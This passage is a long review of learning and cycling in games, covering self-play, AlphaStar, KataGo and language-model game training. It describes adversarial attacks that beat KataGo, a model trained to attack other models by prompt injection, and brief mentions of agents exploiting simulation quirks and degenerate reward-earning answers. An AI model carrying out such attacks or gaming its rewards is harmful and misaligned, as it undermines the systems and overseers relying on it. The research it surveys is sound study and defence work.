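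The proof works by making more players dissatisfied. Suppose both players in matching pennies always show heads. The matcher is satisfied and has to stay put. The mismatcher could switch to tails every time, but that would restart the cycle. If he instead shows tails 75 per cent of the time, neither player is making a best response. Both are then free to change, and they can switch directly to showing heads and tails with equal probability. The theorem doesn't specify which changes the players should make, so a program would still have to search for the path.

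In *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics*, Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023) extended the negative result to rules that may use everyone's payoffs. Their proof, detailed in a 2022 preprint, uses a variant of rock-paper-scissors whose equilibria form a closed loop with six sides. Because the space of all possible strategies has no hole, no continuous motion can draw all of it onto that loop in the way the theorem requires. So under any continuous rule without chance or memory, some starting points don't end up at an equilibrium. For a whole family of similar games with payoffs between 0 and 1, the same is true of approximate equilibria, in which a player could still gain up to about 0.09 by changing strategy.

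The 2023 theorem is narrower than it appears. In *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026) point out that its game depends on numerical coincidences that almost no games have, and that it uses a demanding definition of convergence. Otherwise, a trivial rule works: choose an equilibrium and move straight toward it. But finding the right direction is as hard as computing an equilibrium, and nobody knows a fast way to do that.

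Biggar and colleagues conjecture that this obstacle is general. If every step of a rule were quick to compute and the rule reached equilibrium in every game, there would be a fast way to compute equilibria, which most computer scientists doubt. They show that, under standard assumptions, two families of convergent rules are too hard to compute. They haven't proved the full conjecture, and they give reasons to think the usual methods of proof won't be enough.

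### Settled play in zero-sum games

In zero-sum games, the successful remedies all lead to a fixed mix of moves. The poker program looks up its probabilities in a stored strategy, DeepNash takes them from a trained network, and the optimistic players in matching pennies end up playing heads or tails with equal probability. Once both players use these mixes, neither can gain by predicting the other's probabilities more accurately.

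How the system responds to a new opponent depends on whether it is still learning. Suppose the optimistic matcher has settled on showing heads and tails with equal probability, then meets someone who always shows heads. At η = 0.1, she learns within ten rounds to show heads every time. She is then outguessing again, and an opponent who knows her rule can exploit it.

A system that has stopped learning keeps tossing its coin, even against a player whose next move is obvious.

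## Do systems trained by playing against themselves go in circles?

DeepNash learnt Stratego by playing against itself. This method, called self-play, gives a system an opponent of about its own level throughout training and needs no records of expert games. It has produced programs that beat the best human players at chess and Go, although attackers have since found ways to beat some of the Go programs.

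The simplest form of self-play trains each new version of a system to beat the previous one. Copy A followed much the same rule with single throws in rock-paper-scissors, and it went in a circle.

The same thing can happen in Colonel Blotto, a game that researchers often use to model election campaigns. Each player divides some coins among several areas, and whoever puts more coins on an area wins it. The player with more areas wins the game. Suppose there are ten coins and three areas, and the first version of a system plays 4–3–3. A second version that plays 5–5–0 beats it by taking the first two areas. A third version that plays 6–2–2 beats the second by taking the first and last. But 4–3–3 beats 6–2–2. If the fourth version plays 4–3–3, each new version has beaten the one before it, but the fourth plays the same strategy as the first.

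Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, point out that self-play relies on the assumption that a version that beats its predecessor will also beat all the earlier ones. They compared self-play with three methods that keep a population of past agents. The first trains each new agent against all the earlier ones equally, much as fictitious play responds to the whole record. The second gives more weight to the agents that would be used in an equilibrium among the existing population. The third trains each of those agents only against the ones it already beats or ties with, which exaggerates its strengths.

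With the same amount of training, self-play did worst of four methods in Blotto and in a related game about attracting customers. But that comparison used only the last agent from self-play, and in Blotto any fixed allocation is at a disadvantage against a population that can mix allocations. When Balduzzi and colleagues kept all the agents that self-play had produced, it was still the worst method in the customer game, by a smaller margin, but it slightly beat two of the other three in Blotto. Self-play had found useful strategies in Blotto, but its last agent did not have all of them.

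### Separating strength from circularity

To measure how circular a set of strategies is, we need the win rate for every pair. Let P(*i*, *j*) be the probability that strategy *i* beats strategy *j*, and let A(*i*, *j*) = P(*i*, *j*) − ½, which is positive if *i* is the favourite. With *n* strategies, the strength of *i* is its average margin:

s(*i*) = (1/*n*) × (the sum of A(*i*, *j*) over all *j*)

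The difference in strength explains part of each result, and the circular remainder is whatever is left:

C(*i*, *j*) = A(*i*, *j*) − [s(*i*) − s(*j*)]

Balduzzi and colleagues prove that every symmetric zero-sum game splits into a part determined by the strategies' strengths and a remainder. If the remainder is zero everywhere, one number per strategy explains every result. If the strengths are all zero, each strategy's wins and losses cancel out, as they do in rock-paper-scissors. *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* (2024) notes that this split is unique.

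*Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) gives a real example involving two versions of AlphaGo and an older Go program called Zen. One version of AlphaGo used a value network, which estimates who is winning, and the other used a policy network, which suggests moves. The value version beat the policy version in 70 per cent of games, the policy version beat Zen in every game, and Zen beat the value version in 60 per cent. Measured by average margin, their strengths are +3.3 percentage points for the value version, +10 for the policy version and −13.3 for Zen.

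| Match | Actual win rate of first program | Win rate from strength alone | Circular remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value version against policy version | 70% | 43.3% | +26.7 points |
| Policy version against Zen | 100% | 73.3% | +26.7 points |
| Zen against value version | 60% | 33.3% | +26.7 points |

The remainder is a game of rock-paper-scissors in which each program has the same advantage over the next. With three programs, the remainder always takes this form, because each program's margins in it must add up to zero. When totalled over the table, the squares of the two parts add up to the squares of the actual margins, and by that measure 71 per cent of the variation is circular.

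Predictions based on strength alone get the favourite wrong in two of the three matches. The Elo system, used to rate chess players, gets the same two wrong because it also gives each player a single number and predicts results from the differences. When Balduzzi and colleagues gave each program two extra numbers to describe its place in the circle, the ratings correctly predicted the favourite in all three matches.

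A strategy's strength in this split depends on which others are in the table. Adding a second copy of Zen doubles the policy version's strength from 10 points to 20 and reduces the value version's to zero, though none of the programs has changed. A training method that uses ratings to decide which agents to keep could therefore keep the wrong ones.

A large remainder also doesn't prove a circle exists. *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2022) gives a family of examples. Suppose player 1 beats players 2 and 3 in 55 per cent of games each, and player 2 always beats player 3. Player 1 is the best and there is no circle, but player 2 has a higher average win rate and a higher Elo rating because of its wins against player 3. The split above gives a remainder of 16.7 points for these win rates. So it's also worth checking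 who beats whom.

### How circular are real games?

Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) proved in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* that games such as Go contain enormous circles of strategies, in which each strategy beats the next and the last beats the first. Their proof uses strategies whose opening moves encode an identifying number. In Go, each player can do this through the order in which it places stones on its own half of the board. Both players then look up their numbers in a shared table that specifies the winner, and the loser resigns if necessary. The table can specify any pattern of winners, including a single circle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies. Even tic-tac-toe allows 47 strategies of this kind.

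Nobody would play Go like that, so the existence of these circles is weak evidence that training will run into them. Czarnecki and colleagues measured circularity among more ordinary players in nine games: tic-tac-toe, a version of it in which completing a line loses, Connect Four, Hex on a 3×3 board, Go and Quoridor each on 3×3 and 4×4 boards, and the computer game StarCraft II. For each game except StarCraft, they built 2,000 players that searched ahead to different depths and made different arbitrary choices, including some that deliberately tried to lose. About 1,000 players per game remained after they removed duplicates.

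They then sorted the players into clusters. The top cluster contains every player used in an equilibrium of the sampled game. To get each lower cluster, they removed the players already sorted and found an equilibrium among the rest. A cluster's rank measures its players' strength, and its size measures how many players of similar strength are needed to cover one another's weaknesses.

In all nine games, the clusters were largest among middling players and shrank towards both the best and the worst, giving the shape of a spinning top. In 3×3 Go, even the top cluster contained several players. Games invented by theorists often had a different shape. In Blotto, the clusters kept growing as players got stronger, because better players have to randomize among more allocations. Kuhn poker, a three-card form of poker, showed a similar pattern.

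The StarCraft result is weaker evidence than the others. Its 900 players came from the training of a single system, AlphaStar, in which later players had learnt to beat earlier ones, so the earliest looked as though they were trying to lose. Czarnecki and colleagues acknowledge that the shape describes AlphaStar's players and not necessarily StarCraft itself. *Navigating the Landscape of Multiplayer Games* (2020) also found that the number of circular relations was strongly correlated with strength in AlphaStar's table and in two artificial ones, but not in Hex.

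### How many opponents does training need?

If a game is shaped like a spinning top, a system can stop going in circles by training against enough different opponents. Suppose the strategies form layers, with every strategy in one layer beating every strategy in the layers below. If the training population contains a whole layer, a new strategy that beats the entire population has to come from a higher layer. A strategy from a lower layer would lose, and one from the same layer would already be in the population, so it would have to beat itself. Strategies in real games don't form layers this neat, but Czarnecki and colleagues prove a similar result for their clusters.

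One test of the idea used a simple learner that started with a population of the weakest players. At each step it replaced the oldest member with the weakest player that beat the population on average. With small populations, the learner went in circles in every real game. Larger populations reached higher strength before getting stuck in a circle. Above a critical size, which depended on the game, the learner nearly always reached the best players. A population of one was enough in a game with no circularity, but no population was large enough in a purely circular game.

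Czarnecki and colleagues infer that training needs fewer opponents as a system gets stronger. A system that starts out competent, because it can search ahead or has imitated people, may skip the widest part of the spinning top. This would explain why plain self-play was enough for Go, while StarCraft seemed to need more elaborate training. But the experiment used a fixed list of players, and a neural network in training can invent weak strategies that aren't on it. There is also no practical way to find the critical size in advance, because that would require working through the whole game.

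### AlphaStar's league

In 2019, Oriol Vinyals and colleagues at DeepMind published AlphaStar, the best-known attempt to stop self-play from going in circles. In StarCraft II, the game it plays, players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time, and can see only part of the map. An early attack beats a player who has spent everything on economic growth, a cautious defence beats the early attack, and economic growth beats the cautious defence. A system that trains only against its latest version may therefore stop preparing for an early attack once that version no longer makes one.

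AlphaStar began by imitating human games. It then trained in a league, which kept frozen copies of past players as opponents. Three kinds of player learnt at the same time:

- Main agents were the ones meant to become strong. They played 35 per cent of their matches against current main agents and half against past players from the whole league. The remaining 15 per cent were against earlier main agents that they could no longer beat and past exploiters.
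- Main exploiters trained only to beat the main agents. They didn't need to be good at StarCraft in general, so long as they found a weakness.
- League exploiters looked for weaknesses that the whole league shared.

The league matched players most often with opponents that still beat them. For example, if opponents are weighted by the square of the player's loss rate against them, one that wins half the time comes up 25 times as often as one that wins a tenth of the time. The exploiters regularly went back to imitating people and started again, to find new weaknesses. After 44 days, AlphaStar ranked above 99.8 per cent of active human players.

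Vinyals and colleagues also trained smaller versions with parts of the system removed. Plain self-play reached an Elo rating of 1,519, almost as high as the 1,540 reached by mixing self-play with past opponents. But the self-play agents lost more often to their own past versions, a weakness that a single measure of strength can miss. Adding both kinds of exploiter raised the main agents' rating to 1,824 and made the league as a whole harder to exploit. These tests used one map and one type of army, so they support the league's design but don't show that full-scale training had stopped going in circles.

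### Hide-and-seek

In the same year, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained teams of simulated agents to play hide-and-seek in a space with walls, movable boxes and ramps. Hiders scored a point whenever all of them were out of sight and lost one whenever a seeker could see any of them, and the seekers' scores were the reverse. The hiders had time to prepare before the seekers could move. Any agent could lock an object in place, and only that agent's team could unlock it.

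At first the seekers learnt to chase and the hiders to run. After about 25 million games, the hiders were using boxes to build shelters. By about 100 million, the seekers had learnt to push a ramp against a shelter and climb in. The hiders soon responded by moving the ramps far away and locking them in place before building. After about 380 million games, the seekers found a trick the designers hadn't foreseen. They took a box to a locked ramp, used the ramp to climb onto the box and "surfed" it to the shelter, because the simulation let an agent move a box while standing on it. The hiders then learnt to lock every spare box as well, and the sequence ended there.

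This sequence looks more like progress than a circle, because the hiders' last strategy also works against everything the seekers had tried before. A shelter keeps out chasers, and the locks stop both climbing and surfing. The sequence probably ended because the seekers had nothing left to move, and a bigger world with more kinds of object might have kept it going. The scoring stayed the same while the behaviour changed completely, so we can't tell from the sequence what goals the training had left in the agents.

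### Language models that play themselves

Since 2025, researchers have used self-play to train language models, mainly to improve their general reasoning. Much of this work builds on *SPIRAL* (2025), in which one model plays both sides of three text games: tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and a negotiation over resources. The model is rewarded only at the end of each game, with +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Because moving first is often an advantage, the training compares each result with a running average for that game and side, then makes the moves that led to better-than-average results more likely.

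SPIRAL always trains the model against its current version, without a league that would keep exposing it to old strategies. This should matter more in Kuhn poker than in tic-tac-toe, because play becomes less circular among stronger tic-tac-toe players but not among stronger players of Kuhn poker or Blotto. However, Czarnecki and colleagues sampled only players with fixed moves. A language model can randomise, so a single model could in principle learn the equilibrium mixture in poker.

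The SPIRAL researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, on Kuhn poker alone and reported gains of 8.6 per cent in mathematics and 8.4 per cent in general reasoning. When they left out the separate averages for each side, the model gradually stopped writing out its reasoning before it moved. This collapse was a failure of training and doesn't show whether the model's strategies were going in circles.

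Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *STRATAGEM*, kept SPIRAL's three games and its starting model but changed what the training rewards. Their concern was that a model can win at poker by learning that a king beats a queen, which is no help in mathematics. They had GPT-4 score each game record in two ways. The first score, φ, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how abstract the reasoning is. The second, ψ, runs from −1 to 1 and measures whether the reasoning develops from turn to turn. The adjusted reward signal is

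(game result − usual result) × φ + 0.2 × ψ

This is no longer a zero-sum game. Suppose the usual result is 0. If a player's reasoning develops well (ψ = 1) but is entirely about cards (φ = 0), the training reinforces it by 0.2 whether the player wins or loses. Both players can receive this reinforcement at once, so results about zero-sum play don't directly apply.

The trained model scored 76 per cent on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, about 5 points more than Feng and colleagues got with SPIRAL. Its score rose from 10 to 20 per cent on the AIME 2024 competition and from 3.3 to 13.3 per cent on AIME 2025. Each AIME set has only 30 problems, so each gain is about three problems. On AMC 2023, another competition set, it scored 60 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for the untrained model and 45 per cent for SPIRAL. Increasing the weight on ψ from 0.2 to 0.3 destabilised training. All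 these comparisons measured reasoning, and none involved playing later versions against earlier ones to look for cycling.

In *GAMESMITH*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to increase the number of games. One language model designed a game and another wrote its code, within templates that fixed the scoring and controlled what each player could see. A third model wrote the game again from the same description, and the system rejected the game if the two versions ever differed on an outcome. This produced 26 new games, which together with SPIRAL's three made 29 families with 336 variants. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, played these games against itself, and the small model learnt from the records before it began its own self-play.

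The small model's average score on 13 reasoning benchmarks rose from 45.5 to 62.5 after it learnt from the larger model, and then to 64.9 after self-play. So 17.0 of the 19.4 points came from imitation and only 2.4 from self-play. The same amount of training on records of SPIRAL's three games gave 60.6. Having more games helped, but it didn't add opponents, because the small model faced only its current copy in every game. The benchmark gains don't show whether its play settled in any of them.

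*SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the head-to-head game with one between a designer and a solver, both played by the same model. The designer writes a task as a working program, along with a hint. The solver attempts the task with and without the hint, and the designer's reward is the difference between the two scores. If the solver succeeds 30 per cent of the time alone and 80 per cent with the hint, the reward is 0.5. Impossible and trivial tasks bring no reward, because the hint makes no difference. The designer is therefore rewarded for finding tasks that the solver can almost do.

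With a model of 30 billion parameters, SPADE beat the best method using a fixed set of tasks by an average of 5.3 points over eight benchmarks. It also gained 13.9 points on one test of software tool use and 5.7 on another. Liu and colleagues say that self-play with language models is often unstable, and that earlier methods can collapse when the model runs out of new tasks to pose or learns to produce degenerate answers that still earn rewards. They analyze the equilibrium between designer and solver theoretically, and give examples of tasks becoming more complex over the 384 steps of one run. These examples can't establish whether the solver forgot how to do the early tasks by late in the run.

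The main results of these four projects are all benchmark scores, which don't measure cycling or show that play converged. A model could cycle among three ways of betting in poker while getting steadily better at algebra. Average reward doesn't reveal cycling either, because when one model plays both sides, its wins and losses always cancel. A direct test would save versions of the model during training, play every pair against each other, and split the table of results into a part due to strength and a part due to cycling. Ten saved versions would need only 45 pairings per game.

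### Competing programs in Core War

*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence about convergence. Language models wrote and improved programs for Core War rather than playing it themselves. In this game, programs called warriors fight inside a simulated computer, and a warrior wins by crashing its opponents and being the last one running. Code and data share the same memory, so warriors can overwrite one another and even rewrite themselves. Human players have long described the main styles as stone, paper and scissors, so the game is a natural place to look for circles.

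As in fictitious play, each new warrior has to do well against all the earlier ones, not just the latest. Kumar and colleagues report that warriors from separate runs came to behave alike and became robust in general. The robustness suggests real gains in strength, because we would have no particular reason to expect a program that merely countered its predecessors to do well against others. The similarity between runs is weaker evidence of settled play, because several runs could arrive at the same style while every new warrior within each run still made small changes to beat the ones before it. And because the warriors faced their whole history, we can infer little from their convergence about a language model that trains only against its current self.

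## Is outguessing worth the risk of being outguessed?

Equilibrium play in rock-paper-scissors is safe, but it averages zero points per round even against an opponent with an obvious habit. A player who exploits the habit scores more but becomes more predictable. Suppose an opponent plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. Always throwing paper wins half the rounds and loses a quarter, for an average of 0.25 points per round. But an opponent who notices can switch to scissors and win every round.

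The player can hedge by throwing paper with probability *w* and otherwise choosing uniformly at random. This earns *w*/4 per round against the habit and loses *w* per round to an opponent who always throws scissors. If there is a chance *q* that the opponent has already switched to scissors, the hedge earns on average

(1 − *q*) × *w*/4 − *q* × *w*

This is positive only if *q* is below one fifth, whatever the value of *w*. A smaller *w* only reduces the amount at stake.

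### A better hedge

The player can improve the odds by dropping scissors from the uniform part of the hedge and keeping some rock. Scissors do badly against an opponent who favours rock. Rock only breaks even against that habit, but it beats the scissors that the opponent would use to counter paper.

| Chance of rock, paper, scissors | Earns against the habit | Loses to the best counter |
|---|---|---|
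| ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | 0 | 0 |
| ⅙, ⅔, ⅙ (the hedge with *w* = ½) | 0.125 | 0.5 |
| ⅓, ⅔, 0 | 0.167 | 0.333 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0.25 | 1 |

The third mix throws paper as often as the second, but earns more and risks less. In 2007, Michael Johanson, Martin Zinkevich and Michael Bowling published a general method for finding such mixes, called the restricted Nash response. It assumes that the opponent follows the habit with probability *p* and is otherwise free to play anything, then finds an equilibrium of this altered game. In the example, the answer is uniform play if *p* is below ⅔, the third mix if *p* is between ⅔ and 8/9, and always paper if *p* is higher. Johanson and colleagues proved that no strategy earns more against the modelled opponent unless it is also more exploitable.

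Researchers found that giving up a little of the possible winnings could make a poker strategy much less exploitable. Their method for making this trade still needs a good model of the opponent. In 2009, Johanson and Bowling showed that the method could do badly when the model was based on too few observed hands, and they changed it to rely more on the model in situations that appeared more often in the data.

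### Risking only what the opponent has given away

A restricted Nash response limits the possible loss but doesn't eliminate it. In 2015 Sam Ganzfried and Tuomas Sandholm described how a player can sometimes exploit mistakes while still guaranteeing at least the value of the game on average. The player keeps a running balance that starts at zero. In each round, it considers only strategies whose exploitability is no greater than the balance and picks the one that should earn the most against this opponent. It then works out what its strategy would earn on average against the move the opponent made, subtracts the value of the game, and adds the result to the balance.

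The balance counts average winnings because it isn't safe to gamble lucky wins. Suppose a player throws uniformly at random in two rounds of rock-paper-scissors, except that it always throws paper in the second round if it wins the first. An opponent who knows this rule will respond to a first-round loss by throwing scissors and winning the point back. The first round is worth zero on average, and the player wins it a third of the time, so it loses a third of a point on average over the two rounds.

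In rock-paper-scissors the balance never leaves zero, because uniform play scores zero on average against every throw. A safe player therefore can't exploit the opponent who favours rock. The method works only in games with what Ganzfried and Sandholm call gifts, which are mistakes that lower the opponent's average score even against equilibrium play. If rock-paper-scissors had a fourth throw that lost to all the others, an opponent who used it once would add 1 to the balance, and the player could then safely throw paper with certainty for one round.

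Poker players can give their opponents gifts, such as by folding a hand that can't lose. In Ganzfried and Sandholm's tests on Kuhn poker, the more aggressive safe methods earned more than equilibrium strategies chosen to suit the opponent. The safe methods also did better than an unrestricted best response against strong opponents who changed their play.

### Teaching a false pattern

An opponent can also fake a habit. Suppose a player throws uniformly for 100 rounds while studying the opponent, then switches to the best response. An opponent who knows this can favour rock for those 100 rounds without expecting to lose points, because uniform play gains nothing from the habit. When the player starts throwing paper, the opponent throws scissors and wins every round until the player reacts, gaining ten points if that takes ten rounds. The opponent could make the pattern more convincing by first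 letting the player exploit it for 0.25 points per round, and would still gain overall if this lasted fewer than 40 rounds.

An opponent can teach a player a false pattern and then exploit the player's response, which Sandholm has called the problem of getting taught and exploited. Ganzfried and Sandholm's method avoids this in rock-paper-scissors. It risks only what it has gained on average from the opponent's gifts, which are mistakes that lose against equilibrium play, and favouring rock is not such a mistake. In a game with gifts, an opponent can still teach a false pattern, but on average it can win back no more than it lost while teaching.

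In *Forgetting as a way to avoid deception in a repeated imitation game* (2012), Villacorta, Pelta and Lamata calculated the best way to deceive an opponent of this kind. In their game, an agent chooses among five actions with different payoffs while an imitator tries to guess the choice. The agent receives the action's payoff if the guess is wrong and nothing if it is right. The imitator scores a point for each correct guess and doesn't know the agent's payoffs.

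The imitator guesses each action as often as the agent has chosen it in the past. Always guessing the commonest action would be too predictable, because the agent could avoid it by alternating between its two best actions. If the agent chooses action *j* with a fixed probability α*ⱼ*, the imitator comes to guess it with the same probability, so the agent's average payoff per round is

the sum over all actions of α*ⱼ*(1 − α*ⱼ*)*pⱼ*

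where *pⱼ* is the payoff for action *j*. In one of their cases, the payoffs are 2.5, 1, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. The formula gives its highest value when the agent chooses these actions about 41, 27, 21, 11 and 0 per cent of the time. The agent then earns 0.99 per round, compared with 0.85 from choosing uniformly and 2.5 if nobody were guessing. Staying unpredictable therefore costs it about 60 per cent of what it could have earned.

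The imitator also loses accuracy by being unpredictable. Against this mix, it guesses correctly in about 30 per cent of rounds, whereas always guessing the most common action would be correct in 41 per cent.

Villacorta and colleagues then let the agent use up to four different mixes over 500 rounds. Under the best plans, the agent began by showing the imitator inferior actions and ended by choosing mostly the most valuable ones. The imitator was slow to adapt because it gave old rounds as much weight as new ones. In all 15 sets of payoffs they tried, changing the mix earned more than keeping the best fixed mix.

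But the plans depended on the imitator's long memory. When the imitator remembered only the last 30 rounds, the agent's payoff fell in all 15 cases. In the case above, it fell to about 20 per cent of the maximum. The fixed mix earns twice that, however long the imitator's memory is. A short memory can also hurt the imitator. If it remembered only the last round, an agent who knew this could keep it from ever guessing correctly by never choosing the same action twice in a row.

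In *Automatic Design of Deterministic Sequences of Decisions for a Repeated Imitation Game*, Villacorta, Quesada and Pelta studied a related version of the game and replaced the agent's random choices with a fixed sequence so that its results would vary less from run to run. A fixed sequence might also suit a security company that wants to know in advance where its patrol robot will be. The design assumes that the imitator only counts actions, and an imitator that looked at their order might find a pattern that the counts don't show.

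### The 1999 programming contest

In 1999 the computer scientist Darse Billings organised a contest for programs that play rock-paper-scissors. They played matches of 1,000 throws against each other and against a standard set of "dummy bots". He refused entries that simply threw at random, telling entrants in *RoShamBo Programming Competition* (Billings, 1999) that such a program would be certain to finish in the middle because it couldn't exploit weak opponents.

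Dan Egnor's program Iocaine Powder won all 25 open tournaments, according to results quoted by Boing Boing (2002). *Playing Iterated Rock-Paper-Scissors with an Evolutionary Algorithm* describes it as searching the history of play for matching patterns and adding "Sicilian reasoning", named after a battle of wits in the film *The Princess Bride*.

If a pattern suggests that the opponent will throw rock, the obvious reply is paper. An opponent who expects paper will throw scissors, so the second-level reply is rock. An opponent who expects rock will throw paper, so the third-level reply is scissors. The fourth-level reply is paper again, so there are only three levels to consider. The program can also apply the same predictor to its own past throws, in case the opponent is using it, which gives three more possible replies. *Rock Paper Scissors algorithms* explains that each predictor can therefore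 be used in six ways.

After every round, Egnor's program scored how well each predictor would have done at each level, and it used the combination with the best record. It kept separate scores for long and short stretches of recent play, then used the length that had produced the best choices. This let it respond both to opponents with fixed habits and to those who changed.

One of Iocaine Powder's candidate strategies threw at random. If an opponent was predicting the program well, the other strategies would build up losing records and the random one would have the best record. The program would then switch to random play and stop losing on average, though it couldn't recover the points it had already lost.

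This approach worked well in a field with many predictable players. But Egnor published the source code, according to the ICGA, an association for computer games research, so other programmers could study it and look for ways to beat it. According to one recollection, in the 2025 forum post *Rock Paper Scissors is not solved, in practice*, the best programs around 2016 won close to 80 per cent of their matches against the field. A program throwing at random would win about as many matches as it lost, so outguessing was clearly worth the risk for these programs.

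### How attackers beat superhuman Go programs

The contest programs were designed to exploit their opponents. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, learnt by self-play to play well against anyone, but it can also be exploited. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an attacker by playing it against a frozen copy of KataGo. The attacker searched ahead using its own network for its own moves and KataGo's network for KataGo's replies, so it was an outguessing system that used a copy of its opponent as the predictor. It could get the KataGo network's output for any position but had no access to the network's internals.

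The first attacker got KataGo to pass too early, ending the game while the attacker was ahead on points. With only 0.13 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo, it won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo playing without search. Wang and colleagues then stopped KataGo from passing while the result was in doubt, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games in the next test.

Researchers trained a second attacker against the corrected version of KataGo, a program that plays Go. In Go, a player captures a group of stones by surrounding it. The new attacker lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, then surrounded and captured the ring. KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at over 99 per cent for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring.

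The attacker won 97.3 per cent of games against the original KataGo when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move. Visits measure how much a program searches before it moves, and 4,096 make KataGo much stronger than the best human players. The attacker still won 72 per cent of 50 games when KataGo used 10 million visits per move, which takes more than an hour per move on good consumer hardware. Training the attacker took about 14 per cent as much computation as training KataGo.

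The attacker beats KataGo but loses to human amateurs, who would lose to KataGo, so the three form a circle. Czarnecki and colleagues found that such circles become rarer among strong players, but they didn't train players to look for one particular opponent's weaknesses. One of the researchers behind the attacker, a Go expert, learnt the trick from its games and used it to win more than 90 per cent of his own games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. He even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start.

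KataGo doesn't adapt to its opponent, so beating it didn't require teaching it a false pattern. It also had no safe strategy to fall back on. A rock-paper-scissors player can always return to choosing each move at random with equal probability, but nobody knows an equilibrium strategy for Go, and a program's play can be far from equilibrium in positions that rarely come up in self-play.

### Can training remove the weakness?

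*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences. For the first, KataGo's developers had already been starting a small share of the program's self-play games, since December 2022, from positions where an attacker was building a ring. The improved program could reliably beat the original attacker, but not attackers trained against the improved version.

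In the second defence, Tseng and colleagues alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. In the third, they trained a new Go program that used a vision transformer, a different kind of neural network, in case the weakness came from the older design. The table shows how new attackers did against each defence.

| Defence | Attacker's win rate | Defender's visits per move |
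|---|---|---|
| Practice positions, December 2023 version | 91% | 512 |
| Practice positions, May 2024 version | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence, attacker from the last round | 42% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence, separately trained attacker | 81% | 512 |
| Vision transformer | 78% | 65,536 |

Most of these attackers still captured rings, though of different shapes and sizes. The one that won 91 per cent of games used a new trick. KataGo gave away two stones for no reason, and a rule against repeating positions then stopped it from recapturing.

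The defences did make attacks harder. The separately trained attacker beat the nine-round defender in 81 per cent of games at 512 visits, but in only 4 per cent at 4,096. Each new defender also tended to beat all the earlier attackers, so the training did not simply bring back old weaknesses. But it never taught KataGo the general idea that a ring can be captured, which people can easily explain to a beginner.

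Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play itself is the problem, because a program that always plays an equal with the same blind spots gains little by exploring them. They found that defending against any one attack took little computation. Finding new attacks took 18 times as much computation as training the defences, so a faster way to find them might make it possible to defend against enough of them. The defender could also keep learning during use. The attacker would then lose the advantage of facing a fixed opponent, but it could teach the defender a false pattern.

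### Newer attackers and defenders

Researchers have since applied the alternating approach to language models. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model that learns to attack other models by prompt injection, or hiding instructions in material that the target model reads. The attacker trains at the same time as a varied group of defenders. Defenders trained this way resisted unfamiliar attacks better than defenders trained against fixed attackers. When only the attacker learnt, it mainly learnt to beat the defender it had practised on and did worse against others.

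These results suggest that variety on both sides helps, as it did in AlphaStar's league. But resisting unfamiliar attacks is easier than the test in Go, where each new attacker could train against the finished defender.

*AlphaExploitem* (2026) trains a poker program to remember earlier hands and exploit its opponent's mistakes. The program practises against strong past versions of itself, which give it a sound basic strategy, and against deliberately flawed players. The flawed players never adapt, so they can't mislead it by setting up a false pattern. It also plays a wider selection of its past versions, which also remember earlier hands and can adapt to its play.

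*When Actions Disappear* (2026) tests a different weakness, with an adversary that removes some of a trained program's possible moves. Choosing which moves to remove was 4.8 times as damaging as removing them at random in the largest poker game tested (5,531 states), and 2.2 times as damaging in a version with 50 states. The programs didn't recover with more training. A strategy that is hard to exploit under the original rules can therefore become easy to exploit if an opponent can remove the moves it relies on.

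## How well do language models outguess an opponent over many rounds?

A language model can play any game that fits in a prompt. A program gives it the rules and the record of past rounds, and the model replies with a move. The model's internal settings don't change during the matches described here, so it can learn about its opponent only from that record.

To play matching pennies well, a model has to work out the equilibrium and then choose heads or tails at random with the right probabilities. To do better than break even, it also has to notice the opponent's habits and keep up when the opponent adapts. Experiments since 2025 show that a model can have one of these abilities but lack the next.

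### Working out an equilibrium

Language models are trained on many textbooks, so they may answer a question about the prisoner's dilemma correctly from memory. To prevent this, Nie, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models*, used unnamed zero-sum games with random payoffs. Each player had between two and 20 moves to choose from, and the model had to write down a mixed strategy for both players.

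Let *A* be the table of payoffs to the row player, *p* the mixed strategy proposed for that player and *q* the one proposed for the column player. The answer's exploitability is

max over rows *i* of (*Aq*)*ᵢ* − min over columns *j* of (*p*ᵀ*A*)*ⱼ*

The first term is what the row player could earn with the best counter to *q*. The second is what the row player would earn if the column player played the best counter to *p*. The two are equal only at an equilibrium. Nie and colleagues divided the difference by twice the range of payoffs and counted a result below 0.10 as a success. This threshold is fairly lenient, since an answer in which both players show heads 59 per cent of the time in matching pennies would pass.

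Most of the experiments used Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model. It gave perfect answers for textbook games but solved only 34 per cent of the unnamed games with two moves per player. With three solved examples in the prompt, it solved only 10 per cent. Nie and colleagues then trained the model on games with two or three moves per player. One version learnt to imitate an exact solver's answers. Another was given no answers, only a reward of 1 minus its exploitability.

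| Method | 2×2 games | 3×3 | 5×5 | 7×7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 34% | 18% | 2% | 0% |
| Playing every move equally often | 18% | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| Single move with the best worst case | 72% | 74% | 28% | 10% |
| Model trained on solver's answers | 100% | 97% | 61% | 32% |
| Model trained on exploitability reward | 85% | 66% | 37% | 18% |

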